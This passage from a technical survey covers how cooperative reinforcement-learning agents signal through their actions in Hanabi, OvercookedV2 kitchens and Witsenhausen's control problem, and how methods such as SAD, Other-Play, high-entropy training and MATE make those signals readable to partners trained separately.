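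The proof assumes exact values and beliefs, but trained networks only approximate them. The belief model learns from games played by π₀ but must interpret histories produced by π₁, which may look quite different. *Off-Team Learning* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) identifies this as a weakness of the original method and proposes giving more weight to training games that resemble the ones the model will face. This version scored 24.30 in two-player Hanabi cross-play. The mismatch could be worse in a kitchen, where random cooks rarely complete a soup but π₁ would soon complete several. The model would also have more to infer than a hand of five cards, including where the partner is and what it is carrying when the partner is out of view.

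Off-belief learning also needs a simulator that can start from an imagined state and play on from it. This is possible in OvercookedV2, but not when agents learn in the real world or in software that can't be set to a chosen state.

The proof also assumes that agents take turns, but the two cooks move at the same time. If two players each pull one of two levers at once and score when they match, neither has any past actions to reinterpret, and off-belief learning is the same as self-play. Hu and colleagues suggest splitting each step into turns and hiding the first move until the second player has chosen. However, who goes first can change the resulting policy, so independent designers would also have to agree on the order.

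Each level needs its own belief model and policy, trained one after the other. A single two-player run to level 6 took Forkel and colleagues more than 240 hours on one GPU, compared with more than 40 hours for a PPO run.

Higher levels also diverge between runs. In Hanabi the effect was small, with the gap between self-play and cross-play growing from 0.07 points at level 1 to 0.34 at level 4. The divergence was more serious in the pet game, where a level-1 Alice almost always removes the barrier, so the agents get little practice with the bulb and their estimates for it are noisy. Suppose one run's Alice lights it 11% more often for cats than for dogs. A level-2 Bob who sees the light then gives a cat a probability of just over 0.525, the threshold above which guessing beats the 0.5 points for quitting, so he guesses "cat". Lighting the bulb for a cat now earns the level-2 Alice 10 points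 instead of 5, and the run settles on an arbitrary code that another run may reverse. Hu and colleagues suggest a higher temperature or stronger regularisation, but too much randomness makes a costly signal look worthless, as in the pet game with the 8-point fee.

Finally, the agents don't adapt to a partner within an episode. At level 1, seeing broccoli next to a display reading "tomato" doesn't change how the receiver interprets broccoli on the next order, because it still assumes that a random sender put the broccoli there. With two equally likely recipes, the sender would therefore keep pressing for every order instead of using a single press to teach a code. If one recipe were much more common, the sender would learn to press only for the rarer one, because that needs no code.

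## Training a fixed team to communicate through its actions

Two cooks that will always work together don't need to lose points by pressing the button, because they can use any code that both have learned. The self-play cooks that Gessler and colleagues trained scored about 40 points more per episode with their own partners than the most a pair could score by pressing for every order. The designer can also train the two cooks as one team and give each of them information during training that it won't have in play.

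### Why even a fixed team struggles

Partners that train together can still fail to develop a code, because signaling brings no reward until the receiver responds to it, and watching for signals brings no reward until the sender's choices depend on the recipe.

Foerster, Song and colleagues (2019) study this problem with a small card game in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Each of two players holds card 1 or card 2 and sees only its own. One player picks one of three actions, and the other sees that choice before picking its own action. If both always pick the middle action, they earn 8 points whatever the cards. They can earn 10 on every deal only if the first player's action reveals its card.

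*Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Foerster, 2019) reports that a standard learning method averaged about 9.5 points over 100 runs on this game. If every run ended at either 8 or 10 points, about a quarter of the pairs never learned to communicate.

Exploration makes things worse. A learning agent finds better moves by sometimes acting at random, and this makes its signals less reliable. Suppose a Hanabi player with 20 possible actions acts at random 10% of the time. Otherwise it gives a particular hint only when its partner holds one of the 2% of hands that call for it. The probability of the hint is then 0.9 + 0.1/20 = 0.905 with such a hand and 0.005 with any other. After seeing the hint, the partner should believe it holds such a hand with probability

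0.905 × 0.02 / (0.905 × 0.02 + 0.005 × 0.98) ≈ 0.79.

Without the random moves, it could be certain. Rare, precise messages suffer most from this, and they are often the most useful ones.

### Witsenhausen's problem

The signalling action can also harm the task. Control theorists have studied this conflict since 1968, when Hans Witsenhausen published a problem that takes only a few lines to state.

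Chance draws a number x₀ from a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation σ. The sender sees x₀ exactly and can shift it by any amount u₁, but the team pays k²u₁² for the shift. The receiver sees the shifted number x₁ = x₀ + u₁ only through random noise with a standard deviation of 1. It then subtracts any amount u₂ for free, and the team pays the square of whatever is left:

J = k²u₁² + (x₁ − u₂)²

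The sender has good information but is penalized for moving, while the receiver has poor information but can move without penalty. When a single controller faces penalties and noise of this kind, its best rule is linear, meaning its move is a fixed multiple of its best estimate. Witsenhausen showed that this result fails when two controllers have different information.

Researchers usually test solutions with k = 0.2 and σ = 5. If the sender does nothing and the receiver makes the best estimate, the average cost is 25/26, or about 0.96. If the sender moves every number to zero, the cost is 0.04 × 25 = 1. The best linear rule shrinks the number slightly and hardly improves on doing nothing.

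Witsenhausen's rule moves every positive number to 5 and every negative number to −5. The receiver can almost always tell which of the two it is seeing despite the noise, so it can remove the number completely. Nearly all the remaining cost comes from the sender's moves. Their average square is about 10.1, which at a weight of 0.04 gives a cost of about 0.404. The sender's move therefore both changes the number and lets the receiver recognise it through the noise.

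Rounding to more levels shortens the sender's moves. *A Deterministic Annealing Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (2014) lists the costs that successive researchers reached. In the sloped versions, the sender stops slightly short of each level.

| Sender's rule | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Best linear rule | 0.96 |
| 2 levels (Witsenhausen) | 0.404 |
| 4 levels | 0.190 |
| 5 sloped levels | 0.1701 |
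| 7 sloped levels | 0.16708 |
| 8 sloped levels | 0.16692 |

*General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) reports a seven-level solution from an earlier search, with levels at 0, ±6.5, ±13.2 and ±19.9. With gaps of about 6.5, the sender's moves contribute roughly 0.04 × 6.5²/12 ≈ 0.14 to the total cost, and most of the rest comes from the noise. Closer levels would shorten the moves but cause more misreadings.

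The receiver has to know where the levels are. The seven-level rule has a level at zero and the eight-level rule doesn't, yet their costs differ by only a tenth of a percent. If both use gaps of about 6.5, the levels of one rule lie roughly halfway between those of the other. A receiver that rounded to the wrong set would be off by about 3.25 every time, at a cost of 10.6, which is eleven times the cost of never moving the number.

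Linear rules are still the best for some values of k and σ, and *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (2026) works out which ones. Zhu and Başar's *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (2026) studies a longer chain of controllers, in which each move also affects what the next controller can see. It restricts every controller except the last to linear rules. As the spread of the starting number grows, the team's cost approaches its cost without signalling, so when the spread is very large, any lasting benefit must come from non-linear rules such as rounding.

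### Moving the state or sending a message

John Doyle objected in 2009 that the designers could just connect the two controllers through a separate channel. Grover and Sahai (2010) responded in *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?*, agreeing that if this channel is fast, perfectly reliable and unlimited, linear rules are best and neither controller needs to signal by moving the number. But real channels are noisy and limited.

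In a companion paper, *Implicit and explicit communication in decentralized control*, Grover and Sahai (2010) report that when both routes are noisy, moving the state can beat several designs with a separate channel by an arbitrarily large factor. The comparison assumes that the team's weights on the sender's effort and the receiver's error are the same across designs. Moving the state has this advantage because it can change the number the receiver needs to know into one that is easier to describe, while a message can only describe the existing number.

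This doesn't carry over to the kitchen. The sender can't replace the order with one that is easier to signal, and the button shows the recipe without noise, so a free code saves at most 5 points per order.

Doyle also doubted that the bell curves and squared costs were realistic. Grover and Sahai therefore tried noise with a strict limit. If the noise never exceeds √3, the sender can round its starting number to levels 2√3 apart, and the receiver never misreads the level. Rounding moves a number by at most √3, so the cost is at most 3k², however widely the starting numbers vary. The cost of the best linear rule approaches 1 as the starting numbers spread out, so the ratio of its cost to the rounding rule's cost can grow without limit as k gets smaller.

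They also worked out how to use both routes together. The separate channel should carry the detail that the noise hides, since the receiver can already see the number's rough size. Suppose the levels are 3.25 apart and alternately red and blue, and the channel carries only the colour. Levels of the same colour are still 6.5 apart, so the receiver can distinguish them as well as before. The sender's moves are half as long, and their cost falls from about 0.14 to 0.035.

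*The Control Plant as A Communication Channel* (Chen and Gündüz, 2026) applies the idea to a task that lasts many steps. The sender and receiver jointly steer a system to a target that only the sender knows, and both see the system's state exactly. The sender steers as if it knew only what the receiver has worked out so far, and adds a small push that encodes the error in the receiver's estimate of the target. The receiver can predict the system's movement except for this push and the random disturbances. It subtracts its prediction from the movement it sees and uses the remainder to correct its estimate.

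When the push is as strong as the disturbances, each push halves the variance of the error, so five pushes reduce it to 1/32. A stronger push informs the receiver sooner but knocks the system further off course. In simulations, the scheme's cost was nearly as low as when the receiver was told the target at the start, while the cost when the sender worked alone was typically more than twice as high. Both agents need to know the system's equations, the size of the disturbances, the range of likely targets and the coding scheme. Chen and Gündüz could write the scheme by hand because the message is a single fixed target. In a game such as Hanabi, it's much less clear what a player should say, so the agents have to learn what to communicate as well as how.

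### The Bayesian Action Decoder

Foerster and colleagues' method, the Bayesian Action Decoder (BAD), uses what both agents can see to calculate a *public belief*, the probabilities that an onlooker with only this shared information would give to everything hidden. Both agents can calculate it separately and get the same result.

On each turn, an imaginary coordinator who knows only the public belief and the visible facts chooses a complete table of instructions for the acting agent. In the kitchen, the table might be "if the order is onion, put broccoli on the wall; if it is tomato, leave the wall bare". The sender looks at the order and follows the matching line. The receiver knows the table, so when broccoli appears it can rule out tomato. The receiver is applying Bayes' rule, using its partner's true policy instead of a guess about that policy.

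The method also removes the conflict between exploring and being understood. The coordinator explores by trying different tables, and the agent follows exactly the table it receives, so a code is perfectly readable even the first time the pair uses it.

Two recipes and six actions allow only 36 tables. Two-player Hanabi starts from one of about 6 × 10¹³ possible pairs of hands, so Foerster and colleagues had to approximate. They chose each line of the table separately and tracked probabilities for individual cards instead of whole hands. They updated these probabilities by sampling 3,000 hands during training and 20,000 in the final tests. BAD averaged 23.92 points under the rule that a team losing all its lives scores zero. The better of two hand-written bots averaged 22.99.

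Foerster and colleagues estimate that about 40% of the information passing between BAD agents came from conventions and the rest from literal hints and card counting. In one convention, when an agent named red or yellow, its partner's next move was to play its own newest card more than 80% of the time, whatever the hint literally said about that card. Players usually know least about their newest card, so the convention saves a hint. Another run could just as easily use two other colours. The agents also sometimes tried to play a card that didn't fit to tell their partner something, even though this lost the team a life.

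This works only if both agents have the same network, the same method for updating the belief, and the same random seed, so that they always choose the same table. They must also agree on which facts are public.

### Showing the partner the intended move

Hu and Foerster's Simplified Action Decoder (SAD) keeps BAD's benefit without the explicit belief. During training, each agent chooses two actions per turn. The game carries out the first, which may be random. The second is the action the agent currently estimates to be best, and it is only passed to the partner as an extra input. The partner therefore learns from signals without random noise while the agent keeps exploring. After training, the agents stop exploring and take the action they estimate to be best, so the extra input is no longer necessary.

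In the card game with a safe 8 points, this change raised the average from about 9.5 to 9.97. The results in Hanabi were less clear. These are average scores over 13 training runs:

| Method | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learning | 23.77 | 23.02 | 21.99 | 20.60 |
| Joint value learning | 23.83 | 23.71 | 23.03 | 21.18 |
| SAD | 23.87 | 23.69 | 23.27 | 22.06 |

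Independent learners each estimate the value of their own actions. Joint value learners add the agents' estimates together and train the sum on the team's score. With two players, SAD's lead over joint value learning is about the size of the measurement error, so most of SAD's high score comes from the rest of the training set-up. With five players, the lead is almost a full point.

SAD agents share less during play than BAD agents because each needs only its own copy of the network and its own observations. But all the copies have the same weights, and each agent has learned to recognize only the intentions it saw in training.

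### Rewarding the sender for being understood

Tian and colleagues break the deadlock between sender and receiver by paying the sender directly for informing its partner. Their policy-belief learning alternates between two stages. The agents first update their belief network, which infers hidden information from actions, and then hold it fixed while their policies improve. For a single hidden fact, the reward in this second stage comes to

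reward = points from the game + α · log(b_new / b_best)

Here b_new is the probability that the partner's belief network gives to the true fact after the action, b_best is the highest probability it has given so far, and α sets the weight of the bonus. If a sender's action raises the partner's belief in the right recipe from 0.5 to 0.9, the bonus is log 1.8 ≈ 0.59 before weighting. If the belief then falls back to 0.5, the sender receives a penalty of the same size, and restoring the belief to 0.9 adds no bonus, so the sender can't gain reward by confusing its partner and then correcting the mistake. The bonus also gives the sender a reason to signal before the partner has learned to act on what it infers.

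Tian and colleagues tested this on bidding in contract bridge. Two partners, each seeing only their own 13 cards, take turns to bid, and their final bid sets how many tricks they must win and which suit is trumps. Each bid must be higher than the last, so a bid that tells a partner about one's cards also commits the pair to a harder contract. In this version, the opponents always passed. During training, the agents increasingly passed unless they were very sure of their cards, much like the players who settle for 8 points. The researchers therefore penalized them by the points they could have won whenever both partners passed.

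The comparison of trained agents used 30,000 deals, with six training runs for each method. Agents that ignored their partner learned faster at first, but policy-belief learning overtook them after about 400 iterations. Agents with a belief network but no bonus learned better bidding than those that ignored their partner, but later improved more slowly than those with the bonus. Agents that could recall only the latest bid did worse than those that remembered them all, since the order of bids matters.

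In bridge, both partners used one belief network and one policy network. Tian and colleagues also tested agents with separate belief networks, trained on different data, in a game called Silent Guide. One agent, the guide, knows which of three landmarks is the goal, and the other has to reach it. The guide used its own belief network to estimate what its partner would infer. With the bonus, the guide learned to walk to the goal and its partner learned to follow. Without the bonus, the partner ignored the guide and went to the middle of the three landmarks. The two belief networks still have to be similar, or the guide will earn the bonus for the wrong actions.

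### Reserving actions as a code

In the methods described so far, agents must discover which actions carry information. In *Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) choose these actions in advance. Their Implicit Channel Protocol uses what they call scouting actions, which, apart from changing what the agents can see, either have little effect on the game or all have the same effect. Hints in Hanabi qualify because each uses one token, whatever it names. The choice of hint can therefore carry a message in addition to the hint's literal content, without using extra tokens.

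On its turn, an agent either takes an ordinary action or sends a message. If it sends a message, a network chooses a message number and a fixed table converts the number to a scouting action. Every agent that sees the action converts it back to the number. The designer can fill in the table at random before training, so the agents only have to learn what the numbers should mean. Alternatively, the designer can first train the agents with an ordinary message channel, then replace the channel with the table and train them further.

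With three or more agents, one action can carry a different message for each receiver. Suppose A wants to send B the number 3 and C the number 5, out of eight possible numbers. A sends the remainder when their sum is divided by 8, which is 0. B can see C's cards, so it works out that C's number is 5 and that its own must be 3. C works out its own number the same way from B's cards. This method comes from puzzles in which people guess the colour of their own hats.

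Wang and colleagues tested the protocol on a game in which three agents each have to name a digit that only the others can see. A hint reveals whether one of the seven segments in a partner's digit is lit, as on a calculator display. Games lasted an average of 8.63 turns with the protocol and about 12.4 with standard learning. Three of the turns are guesses, so the agents gave an average of 5.6 hints with the protocol and about 9.4 with standard learning.

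The difference comes from how much information each hint carries. Three random digits contain about 10 bits, and learning whether a segment is on or off gives at most one bit, so a literal reading requires about 10 hints. The standard agents used about that many. But an agent's choice among 14 possible hints can itself carry up to 3.8 bits.

In a grid game where four agents look for goals that only their partners can see, the protocol scored 2.17 times as much as standard learning. In four-player Hanabi, its best run reached 24.91 points, compared with 23.81 for SAD. A program that combines a hand-written hat code with search had already averaged 24.96, so learning hadn't overtaken hand-written rules with four players. Hat codes are much weaker with two players, who have fewer hints to choose from and only one receiver per message.

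The agents share the conversion table and the network weights. They need both because the table only links each message to an action, and the messages get their meaning from training. The protocol also needs suitable actions, and Wang and colleagues leave games without them to future work. In the simple kitchen, putting broccoli on the wall is nearly suitable because no recipe uses broccoli, but it takes the sender several steps, and an ingredient dropped in the wrong place could block a counter.

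### The bill

All of these teams do worse with a new partner who doesn't share their codes. Hu and colleagues paired 12 SAD agents from separate runs, covering four network designs with three random starting points each, and found that the Hanabi score fell from 23.97 points in self-play to 2.52 in cross-play. In one case, an agent named a colour to ask its partner to discard its oldest card, and the partner took this as a request to play the card next to it.

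The size of the drop varies with how the agents are trained. When the agents also had to predict whether each of their own cards was playable, their score with agents from other training runs rose to 17.65, probably because this made them rely more on what the hints literally showed. A published self-play agent scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point.

That agent still did badly with people. Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. They averaged 9.15 points with it, counting points scored before a team lost its last life, which happened in 85% of the games. So its good score with its siblings is weak evidence that an outsider could read its signals.

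*A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) reports that in games of three, four and five players, too, independently learning agents score well with the partners they trained with and poorly with partners from other training runs.

A designer who trains a fixed team this way has to treat it as a unit. Retraining one cook, or replacing it with a newer version, gives the other a partner whose signaling code it may never have seen.

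## Making actions readable to a partner trained separately

Two agents trained separately on the same cooking game have no agreed signals, but they know the same rules and costs and can see many of the same objects. Designers have tried to build on each of these so that the agents use an action in the same way.

### Training with relabelled copies

Other-Play, which Hu and colleagues introduced along with the lever puzzle, relies on the game's symmetries, such as the swap of onion and tomato that turns one broccoli code into its opposite. It makes such codes useless during training, in four steps:

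1. The designer lists the relabellings that leave the game unchanged. In Hanabi these are the 5! = 120 ways of rearranging the five colours.
2. At the start of each training game, the program draws one relabelling at random for each agent and keeps it for the whole game.
3. Each agent sees the game through its own relabelling, and the program translates its actions back.
4. The agents learn from the shared score, as in ordinary self-play.

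This maximises

J_OP(π) = E_φ [ J(π_S, φ(π_R)) ]

where φ is a random relabelling from the list and φ(π_R) is the receiver's policy with its labels changed accordingly. The formula relabels only one agent because relabelling both in the same way changes nothing. If the list is empty, the formula reduces to ordinary self-play.

Suppose the cooks try the code "broccoli means onion soup". In half the training games their labels match, and the code earns 20 points per dish. In the other half, the sender puts out broccoli for what its partner sees as tomato soup, and each dish loses 20. The code averages 0, and the opposite code does too. The button still averages 15 because the program relabels the display and the dispensers together, so a receiver that sees "tomato" light up and fetches what looks to it like a tomato gets the right ingredient. An ingredient in the pot keeps its meaning for the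 same reason.

Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to the Simplified Action Decoder in two-player Hanabi. In two of the four versions, the agents also had to predict whether their own cards were playable.

| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

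Other-Play barely lowered self-play scores, but it didn't remove every code. One agent used a hint of any colour to tell its partner to play its fifth card, a rule that stays the same when the colours are rearranged. The smallest networks from separate runs worked together almost perfectly, while larger ones differed in more ways.

The best of these agents also did better with people. Twenty board game players averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent, and they lost their last life in 45% of games with the first and 85% with the second. Two different people played each deck, one with each agent, and the Other-Play agent scored higher on 15 decks, lower on three, and the same on two.

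### Codes that relabelling leaves alone

*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) showed that Other-Play can have several best policies that don't work with one another, and that it has no consistent way to choose among them. So Hu and colleagues were wrong to argue that if all designers use Other-Play, none can do better by switching to another method.

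*Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich et al., 2025) uses a small game to show how agents trained separately with Other-Play can learn incompatible rules. In each of two rounds, two agents each pull one of two levers, and they score a point if they match. Each sees the other's first choice before making its second. If they match in the first round, they can guarantee a second point by both following the rule "repeat" or both following the rule "switch". Swapping the levers' names leaves each rule unchanged, so Other-Play treats the two rules as unrelated and never trains an agent that repeats to coordinate with one that switches.

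Adding a third lever solves the problem. After a match, repeating is now the only safe choice, because switching leaves two levers to choose from. After a mismatch, only one lever is still unpulled, so both players can choose it. The players match one time in three in the first round and always in the second, for an average of 4/3 points.

The kitchen with the button has the same kind of tie. The sender could press the button for the first order, then put out broccoli whenever the new order is for the same soup as the last one. In another training run, broccoli could mean that the soup has changed. Neither rule depends on which ingredient is onion and which is tomato, so relabelling the ingredients doesn't affect them, and a pair with one cook from each run would get every order after the first wrong. This may partly explain why Other-Play did badly with strangers there. Its cooks averaged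 122 points with their own partners in the simple kitchen, more than the roughly 115 they could have earned by pressing for every order, so some were probably signalling without the button.

Treutlein and colleagues added a tie-breaking rule to Other-Play and proved that the result is optimal for the formal problem. But the rule is arbitrary, and designers who can agree on one could just as well agree on a code. They concluded that the formal problem doesn't capture what zero-shot coordination is for.

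### Learning the symmetries from trained agents

Other-Play needs a list of the game's symmetries, and in a complicated game nobody may know them all. Muglich and colleagues instead look for symmetries in trained agents, and they accept a wider class. An ordinary symmetry has to leave the rules unchanged, while an *expected return symmetry* only has to turn every best self-play policy into another that scores just as well.

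Suppose two agents choose between two actions and must match. Matching on the first action earns a point immediately, and matching on the second earns a point one step later. Swapping the actions changes the rules, so the swap isn't an ordinary symmetry of the game. But both conventions earn the same total, and agents trained separately could settle on either one.

To find such swaps in Hanabi, each designer trains six self-play teams, leaving some randomness in the teams' choices. The designer then picks a pair of actions to swap and trains a small network to relabel what the agents see so that the teams still score well. After trying 64 random swaps this way, the designer uses the 11 that best preserve the score for Other-Play.

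Agents trained with ordinary PPO scored 4.02 in cross-play. Other-Play raised this to 8.61 with the 120 colour rearrangements and to 21.64 with the 11 learned symmetries. All three versions scored about 24 in self-play. The learned symmetries probably did better because they also covered codes like "any colour means play your fifth card", which aren't about particular colours. The base algorithm also matters a lot, since Hu and colleagues got 15.32 from the same 120 rearrangements with a different one.

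The method did much worse in the simple kitchen with a button. Its cooks scored 15.8 in cross-play, compared with 6.7 for the ordinary self-play cooks, a difference worth less than half a soup. The gap between self-play and cross-play shrank, but mostly because the self-play score fell from 162 to 28.

### Making training noisier

The high-entropy method that Forkel and colleagues used needs no list at all, only a larger bonus for random choices. They illustrate it with a game in which two agents each choose A, B or C at the same time:

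| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **B** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **C** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Self-play agents settle on A or on B and earn 2 points. Across runs they average 0, while C earns 1 point with anybody.

With an entropy bonus of strength α, an agent chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(value/α). Suppose its partner picks A slightly more often than B, by a margin *d*. A is then worth 4*d* more than B to the agent, so the agent also picks A more often, by a margin of about *m* · 4*d*/α, where *m* is how often it picks each of the two when it has no preference between them. If α is below 4*m*, the agent's margin is larger than its partner's, and the preference for A grows as they adapt to each other. If α is above 4*m*, each margin is smaller than the last, and the preference dies out. Solving for *m* gives about 0.27, so the threshold is at α ≈ 1.1. Forkel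 and colleagues found it between 1.0 and 1.2 in their training runs.

At that point the agents pick C about 45% of the time, more often than either A or B. They still pick A or B too often to score well, but if they always take their most probable action after training, they pick C every time.

This also suggests why the method works in Hanabi. A code is worth little when the partner often responds at random, and a literal hint keeps more of its value. The benefit in cross-play grows with the size of the team, at least up to four players:

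| Hanabi players | Cross-play, usual bonus | Cross-play, high bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.45 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 21.27 |

The agents with the usual bonus all scored above 24 in self-play, so choosing by self-play scores alone would have led to the wrong setting. Designers don't have to agree on an exact value of α, because two-player agents trained with different values also worked well together when both values were high and fairly close. Networks that see only the latest observation needed a much higher α than networks with memory. Forkel and colleagues suggest that an agent without memory has to convey more with each signal, which requires a more specialised code.

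In some games, such as the pet game with the 8-point fee, no setting works. In the card game Yōkai, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the agents were too random to learn anything useful. Forkel and colleagues have also narrowed their proof after finding a mistake in the part that covered training in finite steps with noisy estimates, which is how people train agents in practice. The theorem now covers only training that follows the exact gradient continuously, though they still expect the broader version to be true.

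### Letting cost and frequency choose the code

All of these methods get rid of arbitrary codes. *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* instead describes a setting in which one code is better than the rest, so separately trained agents have a reason to choose it. The setting requires signals with different costs and messages that occur with different frequencies.

Suppose 80% of orders are for onion soup, and the sender can signal by putting broccoli on either of two counters. Using the near counter costs the team 1 point in lost time, and using the far one costs 3. These are the average costs per order:

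| | Near means onion, far means tomato | Near means tomato, far means onion |
|---|---|---|
| 80% onion orders | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.6 |
| 50% onion orders | 2 | 2 |

The receiver can identify the order under either code, but with unequal order frequencies the first costs 1.2 points less on average. Two designers who have never met can each work this out and choose the same code. The saving is the difference in frequency times the difference in cost, here 0.6 × 2, so the codes tie if the orders are equally common or both counters cost the same. With more messages, the best code gives the lowest-cost signal to the most common message, the next lowest to the next most common, and so on.

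Agents that learn by trial and error may still miss the better code. If a pair has settled on "near means tomato", a sender that uses the near counter for an onion order saves 2 points, but the receiver makes the wrong soup and the team ends up 40 points worse off on that dish. The receiver can't gain by changing alone either, so the worse code is stable, and a run that starts with it will probably keep it.

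In the experiments, a robot walks to a square on a grid, and a camera agent must identify the robot's message from where it stops. Each step uses energy, and some messages are much more common than others. Several squares are equally far from the start. Self-play agents assign these squares to different messages, but the assignment varies between training runs. A partner trained separately can rely only on the distance, so the number of usable messages equals the number of different distances.

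The method finds these equivalent squares by itself. It trains a set of self-play pairs, then looks for relabellings that turn one pair's policy into another's. Other-Play uses the relabellings that fit closely to train a new set of pairs, and the cycle repeats until cross-play scores match self-play scores. In this game the method did as well as Other-Play did when it was given the correct symmetries in advance.

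OvercookedV2 draws all its recipes with equal probability, so recipe frequency can't help separately trained agents settle on a code. A designer who wanted them to find a free code could make one soup more common. The obvious code would then be to leave the wall bare for the common soup and put broccoli there for the rare one.

### Showing agents where their partner is looking

People who want to agree on an object without speaking can look at it and check that the other person is looking too. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* describes a method called MATE that gives agents something similar. Each agent's network computes an attention map, which shows how much weight it gives to each part of the image it sees. MATE adds three things to ordinary training:

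1. Each agent receives its partner's attention map from the previous step as an extra input.
2. An extra training signal rewards an agent for attending to the objects that its partner is about to attend to. A detector, needed only in training, tells the program where the objects are.
3. Other-Play relabels each agent's view, and the program translates the partner's map to match.

One test of MATE is a card game in which two agents have to pick the same one of five cards. They have seven steps to prepare and then choose privately. In training, the cards' colours and positions differ randomly between the two agents' views, so a rule like "always pick the red one" can't work. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

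| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | perfect | chance |
| Other-Play | chance | chance |
| MATE | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| MATE without Other-Play | perfect | chance |
| MATE without the reward for attending to objects | chance | chance |
| MATE without the partner's map | chance | chance |

High-entropy training and an older method that rewards agents for attending to the same place also did no better than chance in cross-play. MATE needs all three of its parts.

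But these results compare agents that can communicate with agents that can't. During the preparation steps an agent can point to cards, but its partner sees only its own cards and whether it is time to choose. Without the attention map no information passes between them, and after relabelling no card stands out, so Other-Play couldn't have beaten chance with any amount of training. Almost any channel would be enough to beat chance. If the agents could see each other point, each could toss a coin after every mismatch to decide whether to keep its own card or switch to its partner's. Half the time they would end up on the same card, and with seven chances they would match more than 99% of the time.

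MATE is therefore better described as adding a channel than as making ordinary actions easier to read. The channel works only with a partner whose network produces such a map and shares it. A robot's gaze might serve the same purpose, but a partner built differently would have nothing to send. The experiments included only agents trained by the same method.

MATE also outperformed ordinary self-play agents in a foraging game where both agents see the whole grid and must stand together to pick each apple. The agents have to settle on the same apple quickly. MATE scored 0.46 in self-play and 0.45 in cross-play, compared with 0.36 and 0.23 for the ordinary agents. A partner's movements also reveal its target in this game, and the map probably helps by revealing it sooner.

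### Demo Cook

The OvercookedV2 layouts without a button are a more direct test of whether strangers can read each other's actions. Gessler and colleagues ran the same four methods there as in the kitchens with a button. Each cell gives the self-play score and then the cross-play score:

| Method | Demo Cook, simple | Demo Cook, wide | Test-Time, simple | Test-Time, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 172 / 36 | about 180 / 40 | 145 / −81 | 194 / −30 |
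| State-augmented | 170 / 112 | 192 / 60 | 161 / −55 | 137 / −12 |
| Other-Play | 149 / 47 | 162 / 62 | 121 / −3 | 175 / −11 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 22 / 1 | 45 / 13 | 35 / 6 | 95 / 23 |

In the Demo Cook layouts, the sender's cooking shows which soup to make, so even unfamiliar partners should be able to cooperate. Yet in the simple kitchen, self-play cooks fell from 172 points with their training partners to 36 with partners trained separately. Cooks trained with state augmentation, which varies the starting states, scored 112. Varying the starting states does not make signals clearer, so at least part of the drop probably had a cause other than misread actions.

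The MATE researchers found another cause in 2026. Gessler and colleagues had given each cook a picture of the whole kitchen in which everything out of sight was blank, so the same surroundings looked different depending on where the cook stood. The new experiments cropped the picture to what the cook could see, with the cook at the centre. These are the cross-play scores in the simple kitchen, with standard errors for the new ones:

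| Method | Whole-kitchen picture (2025) | Centred on the cook (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 36 | 104.2 ± 17.8 |
| Other-Play | 47 | 116.8 ± 10.9 |
| High-entropy training | not tested | 125.3 ± 14.4 |
| MATE | not tested | 132.2 ± 3.0 |

The two columns also differ in network design and other details, and the old figure of 47 is only for reference. But when the researchers ran their own set-up with the old kind of picture, cooks developed extra conventions tied to particular places in the kitchen. Relabelling onions and tomatoes can't remove these conventions, and a cook that can't tell one place from another has less to base them on.

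Much of the difficulty seems not to have been communication. The drop for self-play cooks was originally 136 points, but it was 58 with varied starting states and 63 with the centred picture. Either change removed more than half of the drop without giving the cooks any new way to inform each other. The rest may not all be communication either, because high-entropy agents reached 209 in self-play at one setting, which means that ordinary training was not reaching the highest possible score.

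A high score also doesn't mean the receiver worked out the recipe, because in CoGrid's version of this kitchen the receiver can usually plate whatever the sender has cooked. Inference matters more when a soup is already waiting and the receiver has to decide whether it fits the current order. In one reported example, the sender came back to the pot with an ingredient that revealed the order.

MATE's advantage is also less certain than its first place suggests. It beat high-entropy training by 7 points, well within the error, and Other-Play by 15, not much more than the error. The cooks' views overlapped for only 262 of the 400 steps, so the attention map often added nothing. MATE's results did vary less between pairs, which helps a designer who can't choose the partner. Its self-play score was 143, compared with 168 for ordinary self-play. The 2026 experiments covered only the simple kitchen,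 so nobody knows how much of the drop in the wide kitchen would remain after the same change.

### Kitchens where the code has to form during play

In the Test-Time layouts, the sender has only arbitrary signals, and the game indicates each successful delivery. The best cross-play score there was 23 points, little more than the value of one soup, and most scores were negative.

A receiver that reads the signal the same way throughout an episode can't do well with strangers. If half of the possible senders use one broccoli code and half use the other, either fixed reading averages 0 points per dish, the same as ignoring the wall and guessing, no matter how long the receiver trains.

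The receiver has to revise how it interprets the sender's signals in response to what happens. If the sender keeps to its code, a receiver that learns by trial and error would earn about 120 points over the roughly seven soups that agents trained in self-play deliver in the simple kitchen. A policy can adapt this way if it takes the history into account, and the OvercookedV2 networks have memory.

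A cook that ignores its partner and switches soups after a failure would earn nearly 50 points in an episode, at about 6.7 points per dish. No trained method reached that score in cross-play, so the agents weren't making good use of the delivery signal with partners they hadn't trained with.

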